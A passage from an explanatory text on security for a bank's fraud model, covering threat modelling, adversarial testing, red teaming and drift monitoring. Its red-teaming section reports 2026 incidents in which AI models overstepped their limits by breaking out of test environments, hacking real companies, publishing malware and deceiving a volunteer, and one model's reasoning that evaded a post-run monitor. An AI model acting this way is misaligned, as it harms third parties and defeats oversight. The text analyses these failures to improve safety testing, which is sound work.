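In STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties for machine learning. A model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise. A fraud model that answers every request on time with meaningless scores is therefore unavailable by this definition, even though an ordinary server check would show nothing wrong.

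Their definition of confidentiality is more exact. Let *F* be the model trained on the original training set, and *F′* a model trained on the same set with one record, *e*, replaced by a random one. The training set is confidential if an observer can learn no more about *e* from *F* than from *F′*, whichever record *e* is. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives each new payment the label of the most similar old one, fails this test badly because the old records are part of the model.

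STRIDE-AI also covers assets throughout the lifecycle, not only the finished model. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail to do its job or do something unintended, whether by accident or because of an attacker, and uses the answers to identify the relevant threats. These are spoofing and tampering for labelled data, tampering and denial of service for a trained model, and all six STRIDE threats for a deployed model.

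Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a renewable energy company's system for predicting equipment failures at solar plants. Devices at the plants signed the sensor readings, so an attacker could not easily insert false ones. But the company added the labels afterwards on its own platform, and the signatures did not cover them, so someone with access to that platform could change labels without invalidating any signatures. The bank's model could have the same weakness, since a payment may arrive through a well-protected network and only get its label weeks later.

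In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which Microsoft published in November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised the training data and its supplier. This moves the trust boundary, because a database that the team treated as its own becomes a possible route of attack. Their questions for a security review include how the team would know if somebody had tampered with its data, whether it could return to an earlier model, and what it would take to make the model deny service to legitimate users. At the bank, denying service would mean blocking honest customers' cards.

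They then describe eleven classes of attack, nearly all with suggested defences and a severity rating. They recommend measuring changes in the training data every day to counter targeted poisoning, and suggest a minimum delay between queries to hinder attackers who practise evading detection on the live model. They also recommend features that can only raise suspicion, so that a thief cannot make a payment look safer by adding innocent details.

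The thief who imitates ordinary small purchases does not fit neatly into STRIDE. He poses as the cardholder, which is spoofing, but he does not break into a system or alter any records. Marshall and colleagues compare this sort of evasion to elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains control over what the model decides. Mauri and Damiani list it among the attacks on deployed models, which they link to all six STRIDE threats. The category matters little once a team has listed the threat, but a team that applies the six categories only to its servers and databases may never consider it.

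### Threats to the fraud model

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Phase exposed | Consequence | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest merchant | Get frauds recorded as genuine sales | Replies to customers' complaints, which become labels | Data preparation, at each retraining | The new model lets similar frauds through | Investigators recheck a sample of each merchant's labels |
| Thief with stolen card numbers | Spend without setting off an alarm | Ordinary payments, and seeing which succeed | Deployment | Fraud made up of small purchases gets past the model | Testers make disguised payments, and the model must flag at least 70% |
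| Criminal who has altered a software package | Run code inside the bank | The team's next update | Modelling and deployment | False scores or stolen card data | The team verifies each package's signature and rescores a fixed set of payments |
| Partner company that receives exact scores | Copy the model and rehearse frauds offline | Large numbers of queries | Deployment | Thieves arrive with disguises that already work | Testers try to rebuild the model from what the partner sees |

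The table affects how the bank tests as well as what it tests, because without the threat model the bank would have no reason to sample by merchant. Suppose the merchant handles 400 payments a month and gets 40 fraudulent ones recorded as genuine. If investigators recheck 500 payments chosen at random from all those labelled genuine, they have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If they recheck 50 of the merchant's 400 payments instead, the chance is over 99%.

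The software package is harder to detect. Rescoring old payments will expose a package that changes every score, but not one that acts only on a particular amount or just copies card numbers. Marshall and colleagues say the software underneath a model is still easier to attack than the model itself. They also observe that security engineers and data scientists seldom have each other's skills, so a meeting of data scientists alone could easily leave out this row.

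### When should the team do it?

The first session should take place during business understanding, because some of the best defences are decisions about what to build. The bank can then decide that a merchant's reply doesn't count as a label until an investigator has confirmed it, or that partners will see "high" or "low" instead of exact scores. If it adopts the rule about replies after training on two years of them, it has to relabel the data and start again. In CRISP-DM, the session would fit into task 1.2, where the team already lists risks, and its results could go into the success criteria in task 1.3.

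The team can hold the first session before it has an architecture, because a rough sketch is enough to ask who would gain from a wrong answer and whose claims the bank will accept as true. Finding a gap between a signed reading and an unsigned label takes more detail. The team therefore needs a second session once it knows its data sources and architecture, early enough to add tests to the design in task 4.2.

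After launch, the team should decide whether to meet again based on what has changed in the system. Weekly retraining on the same sources would not require a session, but using shops' own fraud reports as labels would, as would adding a new software library, selling the scores to another bank, or letting the model block payments that it used to flag for a person to check. Limiting the sessions this way avoids the burden ING faced in auditing every new version. Mauri and Damiani also say that a team should repeat the analysis, because nobody can list every possible failure on the first attempt.

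A threat model also needs testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes risk as combining impact and likelihood. In this scheme, the developers' threat model deals with impact, and an independent red team helps assess likelihood by trying the attacks.

### SecMLOps

MLOps is the practice of automating how an organisation trains, deploys and monitors its models. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) adds security tasks to each phase of MLOps and assigns them to eight roles, from the business stakeholder to a dedicated security engineer.

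| Phase | Security work |
|---|---|
| Research and planning | List assets, trace where the data come from, model threats with STRIDE, set security requirements, controls and policies |
| Design | Choose an architecture, model, data sources and technologies that fit those policies |
| Development | Restrict access to the training environment, protect the data, limit what validation results reveal |
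| Deployment | Test against adversarial inputs before launch, monitor performance, drift and attacks, prepare for incidents |

Threat modelling thus comes before design, as it should. The worked example, however, is a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars that other researchers had already designed. Its data-flow diagram has 16 components, each rated for six threats, and six of the 96 ratings are high. A team in the planning phase would not yet have such a detailed diagram, which is another reason for a second session.

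On paper, this comes close to a full safety checkpoint. The table of ratings is a record, and the security policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under two specified attacks before it goes into production. But this criterion is ambiguous because Zhang and colleagues measure performance by the share of pedestrians the detector misses. Under one of the attacks, the miss rate of their protected detector rises from 11.4% to 14.9%. It still finds about 96% as many pedestrians as before, but it also misses 31% more. They also say that the threshold corresponds to their own results, so it was not a demanding test of their detector.

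Their experiments used a standard collection of street photographs from German cities and combined several defences, such as training the detector on altered images. The defences cut the miss rate from 35.6% to 14.9% under an attack that slightly alters the pixels to increase the model's error, and from 21.7% to 12.8% when the researchers corrupted about 10% of the training labels. Without an attack, the defences raised the miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4%. They also increased the detector's processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image.

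These results show that the defences work against attacks the researchers chose, but not that the framework works, because no outside team used it and there was no comparison with a team that skipped threat modelling. Using only two of the defences sometimes worked as well as the full combination, or better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that organisations without established security practices may find the eight roles overwhelming, and that small teams may have to merge some of them.

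### Official guidance

In February 2026, Microsoft announced it was extending its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its practices for building secure software, to cover AI. Threat modelling comes first in its list of six new areas, which also includes mechanisms for shutting an AI system down safely. Microsoft argues that traditional threat models miss attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It also warns against treating security as a checklist. In the announcement, Microsoft left practical guidance for the following months and did not say what would make a threat model inadequate. Microsoft's follow-up, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, explains that threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and outputs, which generative systems often lack.

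Governments have given similar advice since 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA issued joint guidelines for secure AI development, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published. The guidelines cover four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. Threat modelling belongs to the design stage, supplier security to development, and incident planning to deployment.

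In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI turned this kind of advice into requirements in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports 13 principles across five lifecycle phases. According to AI News, organisations must model threats during the design phase, and a financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud has the duties of both a developer and an operator. The firm could not leave all the threat modelling to whoever built the original model. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* adds that organisations should treat a major update as a significant change and reassess their security. A standard like this binds a company only if it chooses to follow it or if a law or contract requires it, but it gives auditors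 specific requirements to check.

### What surveys show about practice

Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security. All 28 knew the SDL for ordinary software and said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Yet of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

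The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, two chose inputs designed to fool the model, and none chose software dependencies, which Marshall and colleagues consider the easier route. The published answers add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations could pick only one, so at least one figure is wrong.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, whom they found largely through their own contacts and online communities. About 17% said that somebody had bypassed one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those doubted that the incident was deliberate. In the clearest case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work, fearing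 that automation would take their jobs, and this made the models worse. A threat model that considered only outside hackers would have missed this risk.

The newest figures come from *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Participants considered information disclosure and tampering the most serious STRIDE threats to models, and most were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege.

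Kakkad and colleagues conclude that people with a security background worry more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background makes no such difference. The data hardly support this. The *p*-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, was 0.035 for one measure of security background and 0.056 for one measure of machine learning background. These values are nearly the same, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also ran six such tests. A standard correction for that number lowers the cut-off to about 0.008, which neither measure of security background meets.

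The studies from 2020 and 2022 suggest that protection was rare, but the field has changed a lot since then, and 12 people are too few to show whether practice has improved. The three surveys measured defences, incidents and worry rather than threat modelling, so the share of teams that write threat models is unknown.

### Why teams skip it

In Grosse and colleagues' survey, half the participants rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next year as low or very low. Participants who dismissed poisoning usually said that outsiders could not reach their training data, while others doubted that anyone had a motive. Outsiders sometimes do lack access, as with one participant whose data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. But the people who sabotaged the labels had access because labelling was their job, and a team that has never drawn its data flows may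 not know who has access.

A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that targeted phishing emails and malware were the main problems, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The analyst is right to deal with phishing first if it is the bigger danger. A threat model is a good way to find out whether it is, because it lists both kinds of attack together.

Teams may also think that somebody else has done the work. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning toolkits to resist attack already, and that some organisations relied on their model supplier for security. A supplier can secure its own software, but it doesn't know that the bank takes its labels from merchants.

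Concerns about accuracy and a lack of training probably matter too. About two-thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' participants thought that security measures could affect a model's accuracy, and the pedestrian detector shows that they can. However, only certain defences reduce accuracy, and finding out which ones the system needs does not. Kakkad and colleagues also questioned 15 students interested in security, nearly all of whom had taken part in hacking competitions. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from the competitions, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning.

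Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences in place if they had already suffered an incident, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. The size of the organisation made no significant difference. A team that waits for its first incident before designing defences will be too late to prevent the harm from that incident.

### Does it reduce harm?

The best-known figures come from ordinary software. Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix security flaws after the Code Red computer worm struck its web servers in 2001, and the SDL grew out of that effort. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft introduced the SDL, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

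These drops are large but weak evidence for threat modelling. The SDL includes many other practices, such as rules for safe coding and automatic checks for bugs, and their effects can't be separated in these figures. The products also differed in other ways, and the number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them. The figures count reported flaws rather than harm to customers, and none of the products was a machine learning model.

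The evidence on threat modelling for machine learning consists of worked examples. The analysis of the solar plants found a gap in the protection of the labels, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have used it. A proper test would give similar teams the same system, have half of them model its threats, and then have independent attackers target all the resulting systems.

For now, the argument for threat modelling is mainly that it costs little compared with the damage it might prevent. A bank can test its own threat model whenever investigators uncover a new kind of fraud, by checking whether the model listed that fraud and whether the assigned test had been run. If most new frauds use routes that nobody listed, the threat-modelling sessions need different participants.

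## When should a model be tested against an adversary?

The bank's threat model led to a test in which investigators make disguised payments and the model must flag at least 70% of them. The team should run this test during modelling, while it can still choose another model, then on the complete system before release, and again after any change that could alter the result. Ordinary evaluation can't replace this test because it estimates a different quantity. Adversarial tests can also cause harm. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real companies, so the test stage needs its own hazard analysis to identify how the test could hurt someone.

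### Average loss and worst loss

Ordinary evaluation estimates a model's average loss on payments like those the bank already receives:

*R(f)* = E[ *L(f(x), y)* ]

Here *f* is the model, and *x* and *y* are again a payment's details and the right answer. The loss *L* is 1 if the model's answer, *f(x)*, differs from *y*, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over payments drawn at random from the bank's normal traffic. The team estimates this average from its held-out payments.

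Adversarial evaluation estimates the average loss after an attacker has changed each payment in the most damaging way available:

*W(f)* = E[ max *L(f(x′), y)* ], with the maximum taken over all *x′* in *A(x)*

*A(x)* is the set of payments that the attacker could send in place of *x*, including *x* itself, and *x′* is any payment in that set. The right answer *y* stays the same because disguising a fraudulent payment doesn't make it genuine. For a genuine payment, *A(x)* contains only *x*, because honest customers aren't trying to fool anyone.

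*W(f)* is never lower than *R(f)*, since an attacker can always leave a payment unchanged, but it can be much higher. Suppose every fraud in the held-out data is above £200, every genuine payment is below £200, and the model flags anything above £200. The model's average loss is zero, but a thief who keeps each purchase to £190 gets past it every time.

Testers should base *A(x)* on the threat model. Their estimate will be too low if they leave out a change that thieves can make, and it may be too high if they include one that no thief could make, such as rewriting the bank's own record of a customer's past spending. Even with the right *A(x)*, testers will usually miss some failures because they cannot try every version of every payment.

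### The fraud model's two scores

The bank's model catches 80% of ordinary frauds. The testers disguise 500 frauds as small everyday purchases, and the model flags 250 of them, or 50%. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points, so the model clearly misses its 70% target.

If a share *a* of fraudsters adopts the disguise, overall recall is 0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.5*a*, or 0.8 − 0.3*a*. The table shows the effect on the bank's 2,000 frauds a month.

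| Fraudsters using the disguise | Overall recall | Missed frauds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 400 |
| 20% | 74% | 520 |
| 40% | 68% | 640 |
| 100% | 50% | 1,000 |

At 40% recall, the unchanged model misses 240 more frauds a month than before. A test set from last year, when hardly anyone used the disguise, would still give a recall of 80%. The adversarial test reveals the problem before launch, whereas monitoring would reveal it only after thieves had used the disguise and the bank had confirmed the frauds.

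The 50% figure covers one disguise tried once, so it understates the worst case. If a thief could try three disguises, each with an independent 50% chance of success, 87.5% of frauds would get through. But counting missed frauds may overstate the damage. A £300 purchase that gets through one time in five earns the thief £60 on average, while a £40 purchase that gets through half the time earns £20. The disguise is more profitable only if the thief can make more than three small purchases for every large one. The testers should estimate the money lost as well as recall, and find out how many attempts a thief gets before the bank blocks the card.

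The target also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every payment will catch every disguised fraud. The bank might require the model to catch 70% of disguised frauds while flagging no more than 5,000 payments a month, as it does now.

### Four places for the test

| When | What the test can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| During modelling | Weaknesses of each candidate model, while the team can still change the data or features | Weaknesses in the finished system, such as a badly chosen threshold |
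| Before release | Failures of the complete system, including its software and human checks | Disguises that nobody has thought of, and the effects of later changes |
| After a material change | Damage from retraining, a new data source or a new defence | New tricks that thieves invent while the system stays the same |
| Continuously in use | Disguises that investigators discover in real frauds | Frauds that nobody reports, and any weakness before thieves first exploit it |

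Problems found by testing during modelling are the easiest to fix, but this testing gives the weakest evidence of safety. If the developers adjust the model until it catches the same 500 disguised payments, its score is a poor measure of how well it catches other disguises. The release test therefore needs new disguises, preferably from people who did not build the model.

The release test is also the one most likely to stop the work. In CRISP-DM, it would come before the team decides whether to deploy (task 5.3). CRISP-ML(Q), a later revision of CRISP-DM, has a robustness task at a similar point.

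Once the model is released, a full round of human testing for every weekly retraining would cause the same delays as ING's audits. The bank could instead replay its saved disguised payments automatically every week, which takes minutes, and bring the testers back after larger changes. A replay shows whether the new model misses disguised payments that the old one caught, but it cannot reveal new tricks. Whenever investigators find a new trick in a real fraud, the team should add an example to the saved payments.

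### Combining defences

Adding a defence is a material change, even if the defence addresses a different threat. In *Landseer* (May 2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues describe software they built to apply defences in different combinations and measure how each affects the others. They started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code, four were designed for tables of data rather than images, and six had bugs that stopped them from running. They used 11 of the remaining 14, and tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs.

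One study found that the stage at which a team applies a defence can matter as much as the choice of defence. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered examples, worked well with removing suspicious examples from the data before training, and the scores for both defences rose by more than 5%. But it conflicted with a post-training defence against poisoned data. The order of two defences within the same stage sometimes mattered too. Defences applied before or during training affected other defences in more than 95% of combinations, for better or worse.

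That last figure is probably too high. Sharma and colleagues counted any change above 2% as an effect, but when they checked whether published defences worked as reported, they accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. Some of the smaller effects may therefore be noise. One of the larger effects is also puzzling. In a combination of five defences, robustness to altered images rose sharply when they added a technique for verifying who owns the model, and they leave the cause to future work.

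Predictions about which defenses conflict can be wrong, so they may not reduce the number of experiments a team needs to run. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier researchers who predicted that adversarial training would be compatible with removing hidden triggers after training, but found in an experiment that the two conflicted.

The bank should not rely on the specific results, because they come from one image classifier, and the study excluded tabular data such as payments. The study does give a good reason to test the whole system after adding a defence, rather than testing the new defence alone. However, Sharma and colleagues assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack, and they reuse the attacks from the original work on each defence. A real attacker could design an attack for the combination.

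### Red teaming general-purpose models

Robustness testing of a classifier can be largely automated. The testers know the right answer for each payment, they define the set of changes an attacker can make, *A(x)*, and a program counts the errors. A general-purpose model, such as one that writes software or operates a computer, accepts almost any text, so nobody can list all of *A(x)*. Many requests also have no single right answer. An expert has to judge whether a reply would help someone build a weapon, taking into account what that person could have found elsewhere.

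Red teams usually want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. These questions need different tests, because a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other. To measure capability, testers often turn the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. Laboratories then compare the results with their capability thresholds. To test the safeguards, the red team has to leave them on and try to get round them.

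Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information (the flag) inside a simulated network. The model works alone through a long series of steps, and early mistakes can affect everything that follows. Testers therefore have to examine what it did along the way as well as whether it found the flag, since a model can succeed and still behave dangerously.

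### Why one round proves little

If a red team tries 300 variations of one attack and all of them fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the attack's true success rate is below about 1%. But an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better, because they learn from failures and repeat whatever works.

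The calculation also covers only the kind of attack that the team tried, and a red team's report of "no successful attacks" may only mean that the testers stopped early. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the testers made, how much time and access they had, and whether they could change their approach after seeing the defences.

Leaving out a type of test can be more serious than making too few attempts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admits in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its pre-release checks had not warned it of the behaviour that led to real break-ins. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and that could not be solved within the permitted limits.

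Anthropic has since built a simulation of that situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in Anthropic's worst incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the rate may differ in real systems.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the earlier incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning included a convincing argument that nothing around the model was real. The live monitors' results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the check.

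### When the test itself causes harm

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations across six runs. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January.

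All four incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. In one exercise, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one.

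The same exercises led to security incidents involving other laboratories' models. Meta announced on 6 August that a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same and said it had notified the laboratories in late July. A source also told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards.

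Google and Anthropic disagree about how much the models are to blame. In Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that the hacked companies suffered no damage, and that this was not misalignment. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure, but had changed its mind by September. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. This hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

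Those experiments also weaken Google's argument. One of Anthropic's research models had stopped by itself when it recognised a real target, but it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so a single stop may be due to chance. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models' behaviour can still be at fault, because it matters most when isolation fails.

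Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it had deliberately connected its models to the internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

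The failures at Irregular were much rarer, which made them hard to catch by sampling. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had finished. Evaluators therefore need to check the network directly before each run and monitor every run as it happens.

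The table gives a basic hazard analysis for such tests. The checks come mainly from changes that Anthropic, AISI and Irregular have made or promised.

| Hazard | What happened in 2026 | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | Supposedly isolated machines had internet access | Verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| Real target | A fictional company's name matched a real website | Search for the name again before each run |
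| Unclear limits | Prompts described the network wrongly and set no boundaries | List the permitted targets and actions as instructions |
| Impossible task | Faulty prompts in some AISI runs led models to conclude that they had to break the limits | Confirm that a solution exists within the limits |
| No live monitoring | Evaluators discovered the behaviour later | Watch each run and end it if the model leaves the exercise |
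| Outdated risk decision | AISI kept internet access as models improved | Justify the access again for each evaluation |

Anthropic's changes come closest to a full safety checkpoint. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until new rules were in place. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify isolation before each evaluation and first have the model try to escape under close supervision.

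Irregular has promised to recheck its exercises before each run and to monitor them better, but its plans are harder to verify. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objects that the company gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes, and set no criteria that outsiders could check. He also points out that rechecking a fictional name helps only if the real website appeared after Irregular designed the exercise.

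Testing a model in full isolation would be safer but might underestimate what it can do. Irregular argues that some exercises need internet access because real attackers use it, and that laboratories usually want results within two or three days. AISI is building finer network controls, which could let a model download the tools it needs while blocking most other connections. This seems a sensible compromise if evaluators test the controls before relying on them.

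The bank's adversarial test is less hazardous, but it needs a similar check. If the testers send 500 disguised payments through the live system, no cardholder will complain, so the bank may later label them as genuine. The next round of training would then make the model more likely to let similarly disguised payments through. The testers can prevent this by using a separate copy of the system, or by tagging their payments and removing them from the training data.

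## How is drift detected after deployment, and who acts on it?

A team can look for drift in the data a model receives, in the scores it produces, and in its error rate once the correct answers are known. The data and scores are available immediately, but they can change without any harm, or barely change while the model gets much worse. The error rate is more informative, but a bank may wait weeks to measure it for a fraud model because customers are slow to notice and report fraud. Even a correct alarm prevents harm only if somebody has the authority and the means to act on it, and who that should be is still an open question among practitioners.

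### Three kinds of drift

Any change in *P(x)*, the mix of payments, is data drift. Statisticians also use narrower terms that specify what stays the same:

- Covariate shift is a change in *P(x)* while *P(y|x)*, the chance that a payment with given details is fraudulent, stays the same. In summer more payments come from abroad, but a given kind of foreign payment is no more suspicious than before.
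- Label shift is a change in *P(y)*, the overall share of fraud, while *P(x|y)* stays the same. After a shop leaks card numbers, fraud doubles, but the new frauds look like the old ones.
- Concept drift is a change in *P(y|x)*, such as the one that follows when thieves switch to small purchases.

Covariate shift leaves the model's error rate on each kind of payment, *e(x)*, unchanged, but the overall error rate can rise if the bank receives more of the payments that the model handles badly. If fraud doubles to 4,000 payments a month through label shift, recall stays at 80% and precision rises from 32% to 49%, but the model misses 800 frauds a month instead of 400. Under concept drift, the model starts to make mistakes on payments that it used to get right.

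Label shift and concept drift overlap. By Bayes' rule, *P(y|x)* = *P(x|y)P(y)*/*P(x)*, so when the fraud rate doubles, almost every payment becomes more likely to be fraudulent. The distinction still helps the team choose a remedy, because moving the model's threshold can often deal with label shift, whereas concept drift usually calls for new labelled examples.

### Comparing the inputs

The simplest check compares the payments arriving now with those in the training data. The team divides a variable, such as the amount, into bands and works out each band's share of payments in both sets. Lenders often combine the differences into a single number, the population stability index (PSI):

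PSI = Σ (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

The sum runs over all the bands. Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so every change adds to the index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) calls the PSI the most widely used measure of its kind and gives Lewis's customary interpretation. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change.

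Suppose large payments become more common at the bank:

| Amount | Training share | Live share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Large | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

An index of 0.12 is worth investigating, but the bank may find nothing wrong. If customers are buying Christmas presents and the thieves have not changed their habits, recall is still 80%, though the model may flag more genuine payments.

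Now suppose the amounts are back at 60/30/10 and 40% of fraudsters adopt the disguise. This moves 800 of the month's 2,000 frauds from large amounts to small ones, and recall falls to 68%. Out of a million payments, small ones rise from 600,000 to 600,800 and large ones fall from 100,000 to 99,200. The index is about 0.0000075, less than a ten-thousandth of the level that would prompt anyone to investigate.

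A lower threshold would not help. If small payments rise from 60% to 60.2% and the other two bands lose 0.1 points each, as they might in any ordinary month, the index is about 0.00002, nearly three times what the fraud produced. The PSI measures changes in *P(x)*, here the share of payments in each band, which the thieves have barely altered. They have mainly changed *P(y|x)* by making small payments more likely to be fraudulent.

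The usual thresholds are poorly justified even for detecting changes in *P(x)*. The review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo's result that the right threshold depends on the number of payments and the number of bands, both of which the usual thresholds ignore. With ten equal bands and a sample of 100 payments, random variation pushes the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. With a million payments it practically never does, so an index of 0.05 would reflect a real change that the usual thresholds would miss. The index for a variable is also infinite if a band is empty in only one of the two sets, as happens when the first customer uses a payment method that did not exist in the training data.

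Input monitoring is still useful because it finds broken data quickly. If a software update raises the share of payments with no recorded country from 1% to 10%, the index for that variable reaches about 0.22 the same day, and the team can fix the fault before it affects many customers.

### Tracking the scores

The team can also monitor the model's outputs, such as the number of payments it flags or the spread of its scores. The outputs combine all the inputs and give most weight to those the model relies on. In the disguise example, the model catches 240 fewer frauds a month, so its flags fall from 5,000 to 4,760.

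A 5% drop in flags is easier to spot than an index of 0.0000075, but a quiet month could cause one too. A manager may also conclude from the drop that there is less fraud, when the model is actually missing more of it.

### Measuring performance when labels arrive late

The bank can count the frauds its model misses only once it has true labels, which arrive at different times. Investigators check flagged payments within days, but the bank usually learns of a missed fraud when the cardholder complains. If cardholders report half of the missed frauds within a month, a count taken then will include only half of them.

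| | Before the disguise | After the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,360 |
| Missed frauds reported within a month | 200 | 320 |
| Missed frauds reported later | 200 | 320 |
| Recall as it appears after one month | 89% | 81% |
| Recall once all reports are in | 80% | 68% |

A team that compares the early figure of 81% with the 80% it measured before launch will think nothing has changed. It should compare each month's figure with the figures for earlier months at the same age, which would reveal the fall from 89% to 81%.

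The bank could find missed frauds sooner by having investigators check a random sample of the payments the model let through. But missed frauds are so rare that 10,000 checks would find about four in a normal month and six in the month of the disguise, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As with the dishonest merchant's labels, checking payments that fit a suspected trick would find more for the same effort. If the model blocks payments automatically, the bank may also be unable to count its false alarms accurately, because it never finds out whether some of the blocked payments were genuine.

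Alarms about performance can be false as well. Suppose recall has slipped to 72% and the bank acts when its estimate falls below 70%. An estimate based on one week's 500 frauds will fall below 70% by chance about one week in six. Using a month's 2,000 frauds cuts that chance to about 2%, but gives thieves longer to exploit a real weakness. Checking many inputs also produces more false alarms. A team that tests 50 inputs a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect two or three false alarms daily and will probably stop reading them.

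A sensible policy is to investigate when the inputs or scores change, but to switch the model off only after confirming errors. Investigators who discover a new fraud method should be able to raise an alert themselves, because one well-understood case can expose a weakness long before the bank has enough labels to measure it statistically.

### Evidence from practice

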